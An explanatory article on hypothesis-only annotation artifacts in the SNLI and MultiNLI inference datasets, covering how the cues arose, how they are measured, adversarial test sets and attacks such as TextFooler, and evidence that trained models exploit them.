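# Hypothesis-only cues in natural language inference, and whether debiasing makes models robust to adversarial attacks

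## The inference task and the hypothesis-only shortcut

Natural language inference (NLI), also called recognising textual entailment, is the task of deciding how the meaning of one short text bears on the truth of another. A program receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. The task became a common test of language understanding because it involves no database to search and no answer to compose, so nearly all the work lies in extracting what the two sentences mean. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) make this case in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* and list some of what a model must handle, including quantifiers, coreference, tense, belief and ambiguous syntax.

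*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reprints an example from the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) that shows all three labels. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" is an entailment, since one woman and two men make three. "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" is neutral because it may be true, but the premise gives no reason why she is selling them. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is a contradiction.

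Williams and colleagues told their annotators that a hypothesis is entailed if it is necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true, contradictory if it is necessarily false or inappropriate, and neutral if it is neither. In practice this standard is looser than logical consequence, because annotators go by what an ordinary person would conclude with ordinary knowledge of the world. A strict reader could object that the woman might be selling on credit and so taking no money, which would remove the contradiction.

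Whether two sentences contradict each other also depends on whether annotators assume that they describe the same situation. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), which introduced SNLI, gives the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. These conflict only if they describe the same sinking. If annotators never assume a shared event, almost the only contradictions involve broad universal claims. If they always assume one, even unrelated sentences count as contradictions, such as one about a Supreme Court appointment and one about somebody's lunch. SNLI reduces the problem by tying each pair to one photograph, so that a dog in the premise and a dog in the hypothesis are very probably the same dog.

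### How workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

About 2,500 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses in SNLI. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph itself, and had to write three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Each hypothesis was labeled according to which of the three it was written as. This produced 570,152 pairs, of which 550,152 form the training set, 10,000 the development set (for tuning) and 10,000 the test set. The labels are close to evenly balanced, so random guessing is right about a third of the time.

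Bowman and colleagues then checked about a tenth of the pairs, including all of the development and test sets. Four more workers labelled each of these pairs, and a label became the "gold" label if at least three of the five people involved had chosen it. About 2% of the pairs had no such majority, and all five people agreed on 58%.

MultiNLI, which Williams and colleagues introduced two years later, kept this procedure but replaced the caption premises with text from ten genres of written and spoken American English, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone conversations. Its premises average 22 words, compared with 14 in SNLI. It has 392,702 training pairs, 20,000 development pairs and 20,000 test pairs. Only five of the genres appear in the training set. Test items from those five are called "matched", and items from the other five are called "mismatched".

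In both corpora, the label came before the hypothesis. Workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one to fit each label. Any habit that people fall into when they invent false sentences quickly will therefore leave a trace in the wording of thousands of hypotheses labeled "contradiction". Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, call such datasets *elicited*, as distinct from *judged* datasets, in which an automatic procedure pairs the two texts and a person supplies only the label.

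The extra round of labelling does not fix this, because it checks whether each label is correct, and most are. Gururangan and colleagues note that the artifacts do not make any particular example wrong, and that the problem is how the examples as a whole are distributed.

### Guessing the label without the premise

Suppose someone who knows how SNLI was made sees only the hypothesis "Nobody is outside". The missing premise is a photo caption, and captions usually describe somebody doing something, often outdoors. The hypothesis denies that anybody is there, so it looks like a worker needed a false sentence and wrote an easy one, which makes "contradiction" an excellent guess. Poliak and colleagues found that "Nobody" appeared 52 times in SNLI hypotheses, always with the contradiction label. The word "outside" suggests entailment instead. Gururangan and colleagues list it among the words most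 typical of entailed hypotheses, probably because workers often made a true sentence by replacing a beach or a field with something vaguer. A classifier that weighs both words would still most likely predict contradiction.

If the premise is instead "Everyone has gone indoors," the hypothesis follows from it and the guess is wrong. The word "nobody" is tied to contradiction by how workers filled in a form, not by its meaning. A word, phrase or length that predicts the label in this way is a *hypothesis-only cue*, and a classifier trained and tested on hypotheses without their premises is a *hypothesis-only model*. Such models label roughly two thirds of the SNLI test set correctly.

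Negation in general is a much weaker cue than "nobody". *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that 58.4% of the SNLI pairs with a negation are contradictions, against the 33.3% expected by chance. Potts points out in *Natural Language Inference*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, that some correlation is natural because negating something is our best way of contradicting it. He still counts it as an artifact, since one could build a dataset in which negation went with the other labels without confusing human readers.

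An answer reached without the premise can be legitimate. "Paris is the capital of France" is true whatever the premise is about, and Poliak and colleagues accept that knowledge of the world may be a fair part of understanding language. They object to statistical irregularities in the data, and they hold that an interesting NLI item should depend on both of its texts. The correct label for "Nobody is outside" depends on both, so a confident answer from the hypothesis alone is suspect.

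A correct answer does not show how a model arrived at it. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) pairs the premise "A person is sleeping" with the hypothesis "Nobody is sleeping". A model that compares the two sentences will answer "contradiction", but so will a model that has only learned to associate "nobody" with that label.

### The models, and what ordinary test accuracy measures

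Four kinds of model recur in the research on this shortcut.

- Sentence encoders turn the premise and the hypothesis into vectors separately and then classify the pair from those vectors; the usual example is InferSent, from Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*.
- Attention models match up parts of the two sentences before deciding: the decomposable attention model (DAM), from *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016), does this without regard to word order, while ESIM, from *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016), also runs a recurrent network over the words in sequence.
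- Pretrained encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa learn first from large amounts of unlabelled text and only afterwards from NLI pairs.
- Prompted language models receive the task as a written instruction, often with a few solved examples and no NLI training at all; *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses SNLI and MultiNLI to evaluate models of this kind.

The first three kinds learn from a training set by adjusting their parameters until their outputs agree with its labels. Researchers then measure accuracy on an unseen test set. This is called *in-distribution accuracy* when the test items were collected in the same way as the training items. In-distribution accuracy improved quickly. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained a range of models on MultiNLI and got 70.5% from InferSent, 83.5% from the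 smaller BERT and 89.9% from the larger RoBERTa.

The cues are in the test set too. Bowman and colleagues made sure that no caption occurs in more than one part of SNLI, so a model cannot gain by memorising premises. But a model can still learn to associate "nobody" with contradiction, because the people who wrote the test hypotheses worked from the same instructions and had the same habits.

MultiNLI's mismatched items are a harder test in that their genres are new to the model, but workers also wrote those hypotheses in the same way. Williams and colleagues found that ESIM trained on MultiNLI scored 72.3% on matched items and 72.1% on mismatched ones, so the change of genre barely lowered its accuracy. The same model scored 60.7% on SNLI, compared with 86.7% for an ESIM trained on SNLI. Cues cannot explain the whole gap, because the style of the premises and the pool of workers also changed.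 But the gap does show that a good in-distribution score guarantees little about accuracy on NLI data from elsewhere.

### Adversarial test sets and search attacks

Testing whether a model depends on a shortcut requires examples on which the shortcut fails. Researchers obtain these examples in two quite different ways and call both "adversarial."

An *adversarial test set* is a fixed collection of items, selected or built so that some known shortcut gives the wrong answer. Selection can be as simple as keeping the test items that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. Items are usually built by editing, and Potts gives examples of two editing methods. In the first, the premise of a training item describes a crying girl and the hypothesis says she is "very sad". The adversarial item changes this to "very unhappy"; the label is still entailment, and a model that can interpret both phrases should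 still predict it. In the second, the premise is "A woman is pulling a child on a sled in the snow", and the adversarial hypothesis has the child pulling the woman.

The basic version of DAM cannot solve the sled item because it ignores word order. The new hypothesis contains exactly the same words as the premise, so the model must give it the same label as a copy of the premise, even though the copy follows from the premise and the new hypothesis does not.

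Such a set tests every model on the same items, so scores are comparable across models and years. It does not require an adversary in the usual sense. Liu and colleagues say in a footnote that some of the sets they use were originally built to probe systematic behaviour, and that they call these sets adversarial only because models do worse on them than on in-domain tests.

A *search attack* has no fixed items. It is a procedure that edits an input again and again, guided by the responses or gradients of the particular model under attack, until that model errs. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), is a typical case:

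1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence moves, which gives a ranking of the words by influence.
2. Starting with the most influential word, it collects close synonyms and discards those that are a different part of speech or shift the meaning of the sentence too far.
3. It tries the remaining candidates on the model. If one of them changes the label, the attack has succeeded; if none does, it keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

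BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.4% to 4.0% under this treatment, using about 60 queries per item. The drop probably overstates the damage somewhat, because some of the edits may have changed the right answer. When people labelled a sample of original and edited sentences, their labels for the two versions agreed in 85% of cases. Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise that mentions a kid. Replacing "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis turns an entailment into a neutral pair, so a model that changes its label to neutral is correct.

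"Robust to attacks" therefore has two meanings. On an adversarial test set, it means accuracy stays close to the in-distribution figure. Under a search attack, it means the attacker rarely succeeds within a set limit on edits and queries, and raising that limit will lower the same model's score. Results also do not fully transfer between models. When Jin and colleagues tested two other models on SNLI items that had fooled one model, those models still labelled between 49% and 68% of the items correctly.

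The two kinds of test may measure different weaknesses. TextFooler does not replace common function words such as "none", so it may leave many negation cues unchanged. A model could stop relying on "nobody" and still give the wrong answer when a word is replaced with a well-chosen synonym.

### The question

*Debiasing* means changing the data, loss or architecture to try to stop a model relying on dataset cues. (The "bias" here is statistical and does not refer to prejudice against social groups.) Many debiasing methods target one known cue and are reported to improve scores on the adversarial test set built around it. In preliminary trials, Liu and colleagues found that methods tied to one model or dataset could do this while lowering scores on other adversarial sets and other NLI datasets. They therefore wanted a single *model-agnostic* method, one that applies to any NLI model, that would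 make the model robust to several distinct attacks without lowering its performance elsewhere.

Can one general method stop the hypothesis-only shortcut, withstand attacks unrelated to that shortcut, and keep in-distribution accuracy? These aims may conflict. When a cue points to the right label, a model that relies on it can answer correctly without using the premise, while a model trained to ignore it must use the premise or risk getting the answer wrong. Stopping the shortcut may also not protect against unrelated attacks, because a model that uses the premise may still use it badly, for instance by counting the words the two sentences share.

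## Where the cues come from and how they are measured

### The workers' habits

The SNLI instructions included a worked example, and many of the cues in the corpus resemble it. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the example gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral hypothesis and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues think this example probably primed the workers. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of SNLI entailments, and purposes such as catching a stick are typical of neutral hypotheses. Priming remains a guess, however, because there was no second group of workers who saw a different example.

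The task itself would also have pushed workers towards certain wordings. An easy way to write a sentence that must be true is to make it less specific than the premise, so in entailments a guitar becomes an instrument, a man becomes a person and an exact number becomes "some" or "at least". Some workers seem to have only deleted words from the premise. In 8.8% of SNLI entailments, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. Entailments are therefore short, and 60% of them have seven tokens (words or punctuation marks) or fewer.

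A neutral hypothesis needs something that the premise neither supports nor rules out. Workers often added an adjective ("tall", "sad"), a superlative ("favorite", "first"), or a reason or purpose. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) gives the example of a premise about a man doing tricks on his dirt bike and a hypothesis that he is practising for BMX, though he may be doing it for fun. These additions make neutral hypotheses longer. Their median length is nine tokens, and half of all hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

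The quickest way to write a contradiction is to say that nobody is there or that the person is doing something incompatible with the caption. Poliak and colleagues list ten frequent words that are typical of SNLI contradictions. Three refer to sleeping, and four more ("Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty") refer to absence. Since most captions describe an activity, "sleeping" contradicts almost any of them. "Naked" contradicts any description of clothes, and "cat" is probably on the list because so many of the photographs show dogs. Poliak and colleagues point out that the protocol gave workers no guidance or incentive to write anything less obvious.

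Each of these habits appears in only a small part of the corpus. Román Jaimes counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in the SNLI training set, all in contradictions, but that is only about 1% of the contradictions there. There are many cues, and most cover few examples, so a list of the most striking words does not show how well the cues together predict the label.

### Accuracy without the premise

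The most direct way to measure the cues' combined effect is to test how well a classifier labels hypotheses without seeing the premises. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier, with only the words and pairs of adjacent words in each hypothesis as input. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set, 53.9% of MultiNLI's matched items and 52.3% of its mismatched items. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%, 35.4% and 35.2%.

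Some of a hypothesis-only classifier's correct answers are lucky guesses. A classifier that knew the label for half of the SNLI items and guessed at random on the rest would also score about 67%. For the matched MultiNLI items, the same calculation puts the share of known labels at a little under a third. This share is still substantial, but it is smaller than in SNLI, perhaps because MultiNLI's ten genres do not all lead annotators to write the same easy falsehoods.

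The result also depends on the classifier. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, got 63.3% on SNLI from Naive Bayes, which multiplies the evidence from each word. Poliak and colleagues got 69.0% from an InferSent encoder given only the hypothesis. Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-small, a pretrained encoder, and got 61.6% from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% from both sentences. Each hypothesis-only figure is a lower bound on how accurately labels can be predicted from the hypothesis, because a better classifier may find cues that a worse one missed.

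Poliak and colleagues recommend reporting the hypothesis-only score alongside any new NLI result, in place of the majority baseline. On SNLI, a model with 65% accuracy is well above the majority baseline of 34.3% but below the hypothesis-only score of 69.0%.

### Finding the individual cues

Accuracy does not show which words are responsible. For that, Gururangan and colleagues used *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

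PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

This equals log [ p(label given word) / p(label) ]. It is zero when the word carries no information about the label and positive when the two occur together more often than chance.

In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) report that "nobody", for example, occurs in at least 500 SNLI training hypotheses, and that 99.7% of the hypotheses containing it are contradictions. With three balanced labels, p(contradiction) is about 0.333, so the PMI between "nobody" and contradiction is ln(0.997/0.333), or about 1.1, which is close to the maximum of ln 3.

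But a word that occurs only once always reaches that maximum, because its one occurrence must have some label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore applied "add-100 smoothing" to the raw counts. If this means adding 100 imaginary occurrences under each label, a word with ten occurrences, all in contradictions, goes from 10 out of 10 to 110 out of 310, and its PMI falls from 1.10 to 0.06. The PMI of "nobody", with 500 occurrences, falls only to about 0.81. The smoothing keeps rare words off the list, but the choice of 100 is arbitrary.

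*HypoNLI* uses a simpler measure and applies it to phrases as well as words. The *pattern probability* p(label given pattern) is the number of hypotheses that contain the pattern and have the label, divided by the number that contain the pattern. A pattern can have up to three words, with limited gaps between them, and must occur in at least 50 training items. The gaps allow a pattern to match a template that workers filled with different words. Hypotheses containing "outdoors" are labelled entailment 78.8% of the time, but this rises to 95.9% for those made up of "A", two more words and "outdoors". Hypotheses containing "tall human" are labelled neutral 99.7% of the time.

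These patterns account for nearly all of fastText's accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the patterns alone, and it scored 64.4% on SNLI, compared with 60.2% for one that used single words and 67.2% for their own run of fastText. On the mismatched MultiNLI items, it scored slightly higher than fastText (52.9% to 52.5%). The word "Nobody" goes with the contradiction label 99.7% of the time in SNLI but only 77.1% in MultiNLI, as one would expect if much of the association comes from how people wrote SNLI.

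PMI and pattern probability rank single words in the same order when the labels are balanced, because p(label) is then the same for every word. Neither takes account of how much evidence there is, apart from the arbitrary cutoffs. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replace the cutoffs with a standard statistical test:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the observed share of the label among the word's occurrences, p₀ is the share expected by chance (one third for SNLI) and n is the number of occurrences. For "Nobody", with n at its minimum of 500, z is (0.997 − 0.333) / √(0.222/500), or about 31. The true value is higher because the word occurs more than 500 times. Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold, a z of about 5, because they tested about 28,000 words at once.

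The two measures can disagree sharply. Román Jaimes published counts for some common word pairs in SNLI, from which the values below follow.

| Word pair | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI, unsmoothed | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody is" | 1,784 | 100% | 1.10 | 60 |
| "is sleeping" | 3,737 | 86% | 0.95 | 68 |
| "in the" | 33,127 | 42% | 0.23 | 33 |

"In the" has a very low PMI, but its z-value is far above the threshold because a lean of nine percentage points over 33,127 occurrences is very unlikely to be chance. Gardner and colleagues found many single words of this kind. "To" and "for" have the highest z-values for neutral, which fits the habit of adding a purpose, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

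Román Jaimes regards "in the" as noise. A common alternative to PMI, *local mutual information*, multiplies the log ratio by the number of times the phrase and label occur together, and it puts "in the" at the top of the list for contradiction. He multiplies by the logarithm of that count instead. This moves "nobody is" to the top, and the first fifteen pairs all have a contradiction share of at least 83%. His list is better for finding cues that could determine an answer by themselves, while the z-statistic is better for finding all the ways a corpus is skewed.

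The z-values are probably too high, because the test treats every occurrence as an independent draw, but about 2,500 people wrote SNLI and each person tends to repeat favourite phrases. This should matter less for the ranking of words. Z-values also grow with the size of the corpus, so a small corpus can look cleaner than a large one written in exactly the same way. When Gardner and colleagues repeated the analysis on 24% of SNLI, far fewer words crossed the threshold.

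More data of the same kind will not remove the skew. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of biased writing, for a task with two labels. A person draws an example from an unbiased pool. If it pairs a certain word with the "wrong" label, the person discards it with probability r and draws again. Among the examples that survive, the share of the word's occurrences that have the "right" label is

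p(label given word) = 1 / (2 − r)

This probability is one half when r = 0, as expected, and two thirds when r = 0.5. It approaches 1 as r approaches 1. The formula does not depend on the number of examples, so a larger corpus has the same bias and only makes it easier to detect.

### Datasets that people did not write to order

If workers' habits cause the cues, datasets made in other ways should have fewer of them. Poliak and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only model on ten datasets: two elicited (SNLI and MultiNLI), five judged, and three "recast", which a program had converted from data for another language task. The figures are test accuracies, except for MultiNLI, where they come from the matched development set.

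| Dataset | Type | Source of the hypotheses | Pairs | Hypothesis-only | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | Workers | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Elicited | Workers | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | Judged | Science questions and their answers | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Judged | Automatically generated statements | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SICK | Judged | Captions altered by rules | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
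| MPE | Judged | Simplified captions | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | Judged | Premise with an adjective added or removed | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SPR | Recast | Templates about participants in an event | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Recast | Premise with one word replaced | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Recast | Premise with its pronoun replaced by a noun | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

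The hypothesis-only model beat the majority-label baseline on six of the ten datasets. The gain was largest on SNLI, but it was about the same on SPR (21 points) as on MultiNLI (20), even though no one was asked to write SPR's hypotheses. Poliak and colleagues conclude that there is no clear trend by how a dataset was built.

The two recast datasets with gains also contain quite different kinds of cue. SPR contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can label without a premise by knowing that people are sentient and campaigns are not. In FN+, the cue seems to be bad grammar. A program created each hypothesis by replacing one word in the premise, and poor replacements tended to produce hypotheses that were both ungrammatical and not entailed. In samples of 50 hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly, Poliak and colleagues found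 that 88% of those labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those labelled as not entailed.

The four datasets with no gain are the four smallest, with no more than about 10,000 pairs each. These judged and recast datasets may be free of hypothesis-only cues, or they may have too few examples for a classifier to learn the cues.

The same problem affects Tsuchiya's otherwise well-chosen comparison of SNLI with SICK. Both corpora draw on captions of the same collection of photographs, and their sentences are similar in length and vocabulary. Workers wrote the SNLI hypotheses, while hand-crafted rules produced the SICK sentences from existing ones. Naive Bayes beat the majority label by 29 points on SNLI but only matched it on SICK, at 56.7%. Tsuchiya suggests that the difference in how the sentences were produced may explain this.

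That may well be right, but training size could also explain some of the difference. Tsuchiya's classifier had 549,367 training pairs from SNLI and only 4,500 from SICK. It labeled all but eight of the 4,927 SICK test pairs "neutral", so it had learned almost nothing from that dataset. Gururangan and colleagues also cite earlier work that found negation was highly predictive of the label in SICK. Training the same classifier on 4,500 SNLI pairs would show how much of the difference is due to size.

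### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models are a cheap replacement for crowd workers, and they might not reproduce the workers' writing habits. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested this by giving GPT-4, Llama-2 70b, Mistral 7b and PaLM 2 the instructions that the SNLI workers had received, with small changes to the output format. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises and for a separate set of evaluation premises, which gave 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs per model.

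The researchers first checked whether the models' hypotheses fit the intended labels, by labelling 300 pairs from each source themselves. They agreed with GPT-4's intended label 94.3% of the time, slightly more often than with SNLI's own labels (92.7%). The figures for Llama-2 and Mistral were 89.7% and 83.7%, and most of the errors were in entailments. PaLM 2 reached only 77.0%, so they dropped it. They also checked for copying by comparing each hypothesis with the SNLI hypothesis for the same premise and label. On average, about a fifth of the distinct words across the two hypotheses appeared in both, which rules out wholesale copying.

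They then trained hypothesis-only models on each dataset and tested every model on every dataset. The accuracies for BERT were as follows.

| Trained on hypotheses from | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama-2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama-2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

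When the same language model wrote the training and test hypotheses, BERT scored between 86% and 96% without seeing a premise, compared with 72% on the human-written SNLI corpus. Naive Bayes scored 80% to 92% on the machine-written datasets and 64% on SNLI. With only its ten most informative words, Naive Bayes still passed 60% on each machine-written dataset but barely beat the majority label on SNLI.

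Surprisingly, a classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses labelled 88% of GPT-4's correctly (top right of the table), 16 points more than on new hypotheses by humans. For Naive Bayes the figures are 82% and 64%. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4's hypotheses contain many of the same cues as the workers', but more consistently. In the other direction, BERT trained on GPT-4's hypotheses reached only 65% on SNLI, as one would expect if thousands of workers wrote in more varied ways than one model.

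The word lists support this. The models used "person", "activity" and "outdoors" in entailments, and "friends", "trying" and "fun" in neutral hypotheses. Their contradictions often describe an action incompatible with the premise, and the same few actions recur. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, which is over a fifth of them if the three labels are equally common. "Sitting on a bench" occurs more than 10,000 times in Mistral's hypotheses.

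Some of the giveaway words that Proebsting and Poliak name also appear in the prompt, in the example with the two dogs: "There" for GPT-4's entailments, "catch" for Llama-2's neutral hypotheses, and "sitting" and "couch" for Mistral's contradictions. Language models are known to copy from their prompts, so this overlap makes priming a more plausible explanation for the workers' habits too. But the researchers used only one prompt, so their study, like the original corpus, lacks a control with different examples.

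A longer version, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), adds an analysis of gender stereotypes in the hypotheses and describes the limits of the comparison. Workers were advised not to reuse the same sentence and could remember what they had written, but the models answered one premise at a time and so could not follow this advice. Workers could also ask questions. The models may have seen SNLI during training, and an attempt to test this with models whose training data is public failed because those models could not write accurate entailments. The researchers read thousands of examples and concluded that the hypotheses were not paraphrases of SNLI, which makes direct leakage less likely.

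All of these models date from 2023, and the researchers deliberately left the output unfiltered. Newer models or more varied prompts might produce fewer cues. The study does show that good labels do not prevent cues, since GPT-4 had the best labels of any source and also the most predictable hypotheses.

### Which correlations are spurious

The disagreement over "in the" is about what makes a correlation spurious. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which every label is equally likely given any single feature, such as the presence of a word. They argue that language understanding tasks are competency problems, so every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, however natural it looks.

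Gardner and colleagues argue that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" usually signals praise in a film review, but negation or sarcasm can reverse it, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They accept that a program for sorting real reviews should use "amazing", but object to its use in a test of understanding, because a program could then pass by knowing which words are common in reviews.

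*HypoNLI* reports that the word "animal" goes with entailment 68.5% of the time in SNLI. One reason is that dogs really are animals. Under the strict definition, inferring entailment from "animal" counts as using a cue only when the premise is unknown. The inference from "dog" to "animal" is legitimate because it depends on one word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. A model could still learn it from a corpus with equal numbers of entailed, neutral and contradictory hypotheses about animals. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the items a hypothesis-only model classifies easily could stop a main model from learning such relations. Their warning is compatible with the definition, and it is a good reason to balance a corpus across labels instead of deleting from it.

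Eisenstein (2022) raises a more serious objection in *Informativeness and Invariance*, that almost no natural text could meet the strict standard. He imagines very simple restaurant reviews in which nine out of ten reviewers, whether or not they liked the food, use a plain verb, as in "the pizza was amazing", and the tenth uses a negated one, as in "the pizza wasn't disappointing". Positive adjectives then appear in 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones. For the adjective to carry no information, reviewers would have to use negation exactly half the time. People do not write that way, and using negation less often is not a bias in any ordinary sense.

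Eisenstein proposes also asking whether changing a word changes the label. If the reviewers in a corpus happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" will predict a positive label. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a given review does not change whether the review is positive, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does. He would focus on words like "pizza", which predict the label without affecting it, because such correlations can easily reverse in another set of reviews. Identifying these words requires knowledge of the task and can't be done just by counting words and labels.

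This works less well for NLI than for reviews. Replacing "nobody" with "somebody" in "Nobody is outside" often changes the correct label, and removing "tall" from "a tall human is standing" can turn a neutral hypothesis into an entailment. Most of the words on the lists above are like this, because almost any content word can affect whether a hypothesis follows from its premise. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) describes negation in NLI as *necessary* but not *sufficient*, meaning that a reader needs it to determine the label but also needs other information. The paper contrasts this with a director's name in a film review, which a model can safely ignore. Eisenstein says that his test cannot distinguish negation from an ordinary adjective, and that treating negation as especially suspect needs further justification.

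For NLI, then, the strict standard that neither text alone should give the label away is more useful as a target for test data than as a description of language. A model still should not ignore words just because they are cues. If it ignored "nobody", it could not tell "Nobody is outside" from "Somebody is outside".

This makes debiasing harder, because a hypothesis-only model uses whatever predicts the label, whether that is a worker's habit, a fact about the world such as experts being sentient, or a word the main model needs to understand the sentence. A method that discourages the main model from relying on any cue a hypothesis-only model can use therefore applies the strict definition in practice, and risks discouraging legitimate uses of the same words.

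## Evidence that trained models use the cues

A high hypothesis-only score shows that the hypotheses contain cues to the label, but not that a model given both sentences uses those cues, because the score comes from a different model that was never given the premises. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to a person learning the task from examples whose wording gives away the answer. If the teacher hides the premises, the person can learn only the giveaways, but if the teacher shows them, the same person may learn to do the task properly.

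Researchers have not always distinguished between showing that a cue exists and showing that trained models use it. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) treats an above-chance score on part of the input as a hint that models learn to exploit the correlation between that part and the label. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) takes the stricter view that such a score establishes only that a cue exists.

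Deleting the premise at test time does not reliably show whether a model trained on both sentences relies on the hypothesis. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. The model was never trained on items without a premise, so an unchanged answer could mean that it relies on the hypothesis or just that it behaves oddly on unfamiliar input. The better tests keep both sentences and look at items where the cue points to the wrong label.

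### Two ways to build a Hard subset

Gururangan and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only fastText classifier on the test set and called the items it labelled correctly Easy and the rest Hard. On SNLI, about 67% of the items are Easy and 33%, or roughly 3,200, are Hard. The SNLI Hard subset is the *classifier-hard set*, which later work abbreviates to PI-CD.

In *HypoNLI*, Liu and colleagues used their phrase patterns instead. For SNLI, they kept every pattern that appears with one label more than 80% of the time in the training data. A test item is Easy if all the strong patterns in its hypothesis point to its correct label, and Hard if all of them point to some other label. They left out items that had strong patterns of both kinds.

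In one of their Hard items, the premise describes a bare-chested man pushing his head and one arm through a toilet seat. The hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat", and the recorded label is entailment. The hypothesis contains two strong patterns, "no", which occurs with contradiction 82.7% of the time, and "his way", which occurs with neutral 82.4% of the time. A model that follows either pattern gets the item wrong. If the label had been neutral, "his way" would have agreed with it and "no" would not, so the item would have gone into neither subset.

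This rule selects far fewer items than the first, only 327 Hard and 1,760 Easy from the SNLI test set, together about a fifth of the total. MultiNLI's patterns are weaker, so Liu and colleagues lowered its threshold to 70% and got 371 Hard and 1,085 Easy items from the mismatched development set. The 371 Hard items are the *pattern-hard set*, or PI-SP.

### Accuracy on Easy and Hard items

The table gives accuracies for models trained on SNLI with both the premise and the hypothesis, and without debiasing. BERT and RoBERTa are the smaller "base" versions.

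| Model | How the items were split | Full test set | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | Classifier | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | Classifier | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| InferSent | Patterns | 84.5% | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| DAM | Patterns | 85.8% | 97.8% | 62.1% |
| BERT | Patterns | 90.5% | 98.2% | 71.2% |
| RoBERTa | Patterns | 91.7% | 98.9% | 75.8% |

The classifier split covers the whole test set, so DAM's full score should be the weighted average of its scores on the two subsets, and it is to within rounding (0.67 × 92.4 + 0.33 × 69.4 = 84.8). The evidence that DAM uses the cues is its 23-point higher accuracy on the Easy subset. Gururangan and colleagues stress that most of the models' success comes from Easy items. These items do supply 73% of DAM's correct answers, but they also make up 67% of the test set, so even a model that ignored the cues completely would get about two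 thirds of its correct answers from them.

Most items fall outside the pattern split and serve as a rough baseline. The published figures imply that InferSent labelled about 83% of them correctly and RoBERTa about 91%. On items whose patterns agree with the label, accuracy was about 14 points above this baseline for InferSent and 8 points above it for RoBERTa. On items whose patterns disagree with the label, it was about 24 and 15 points below.

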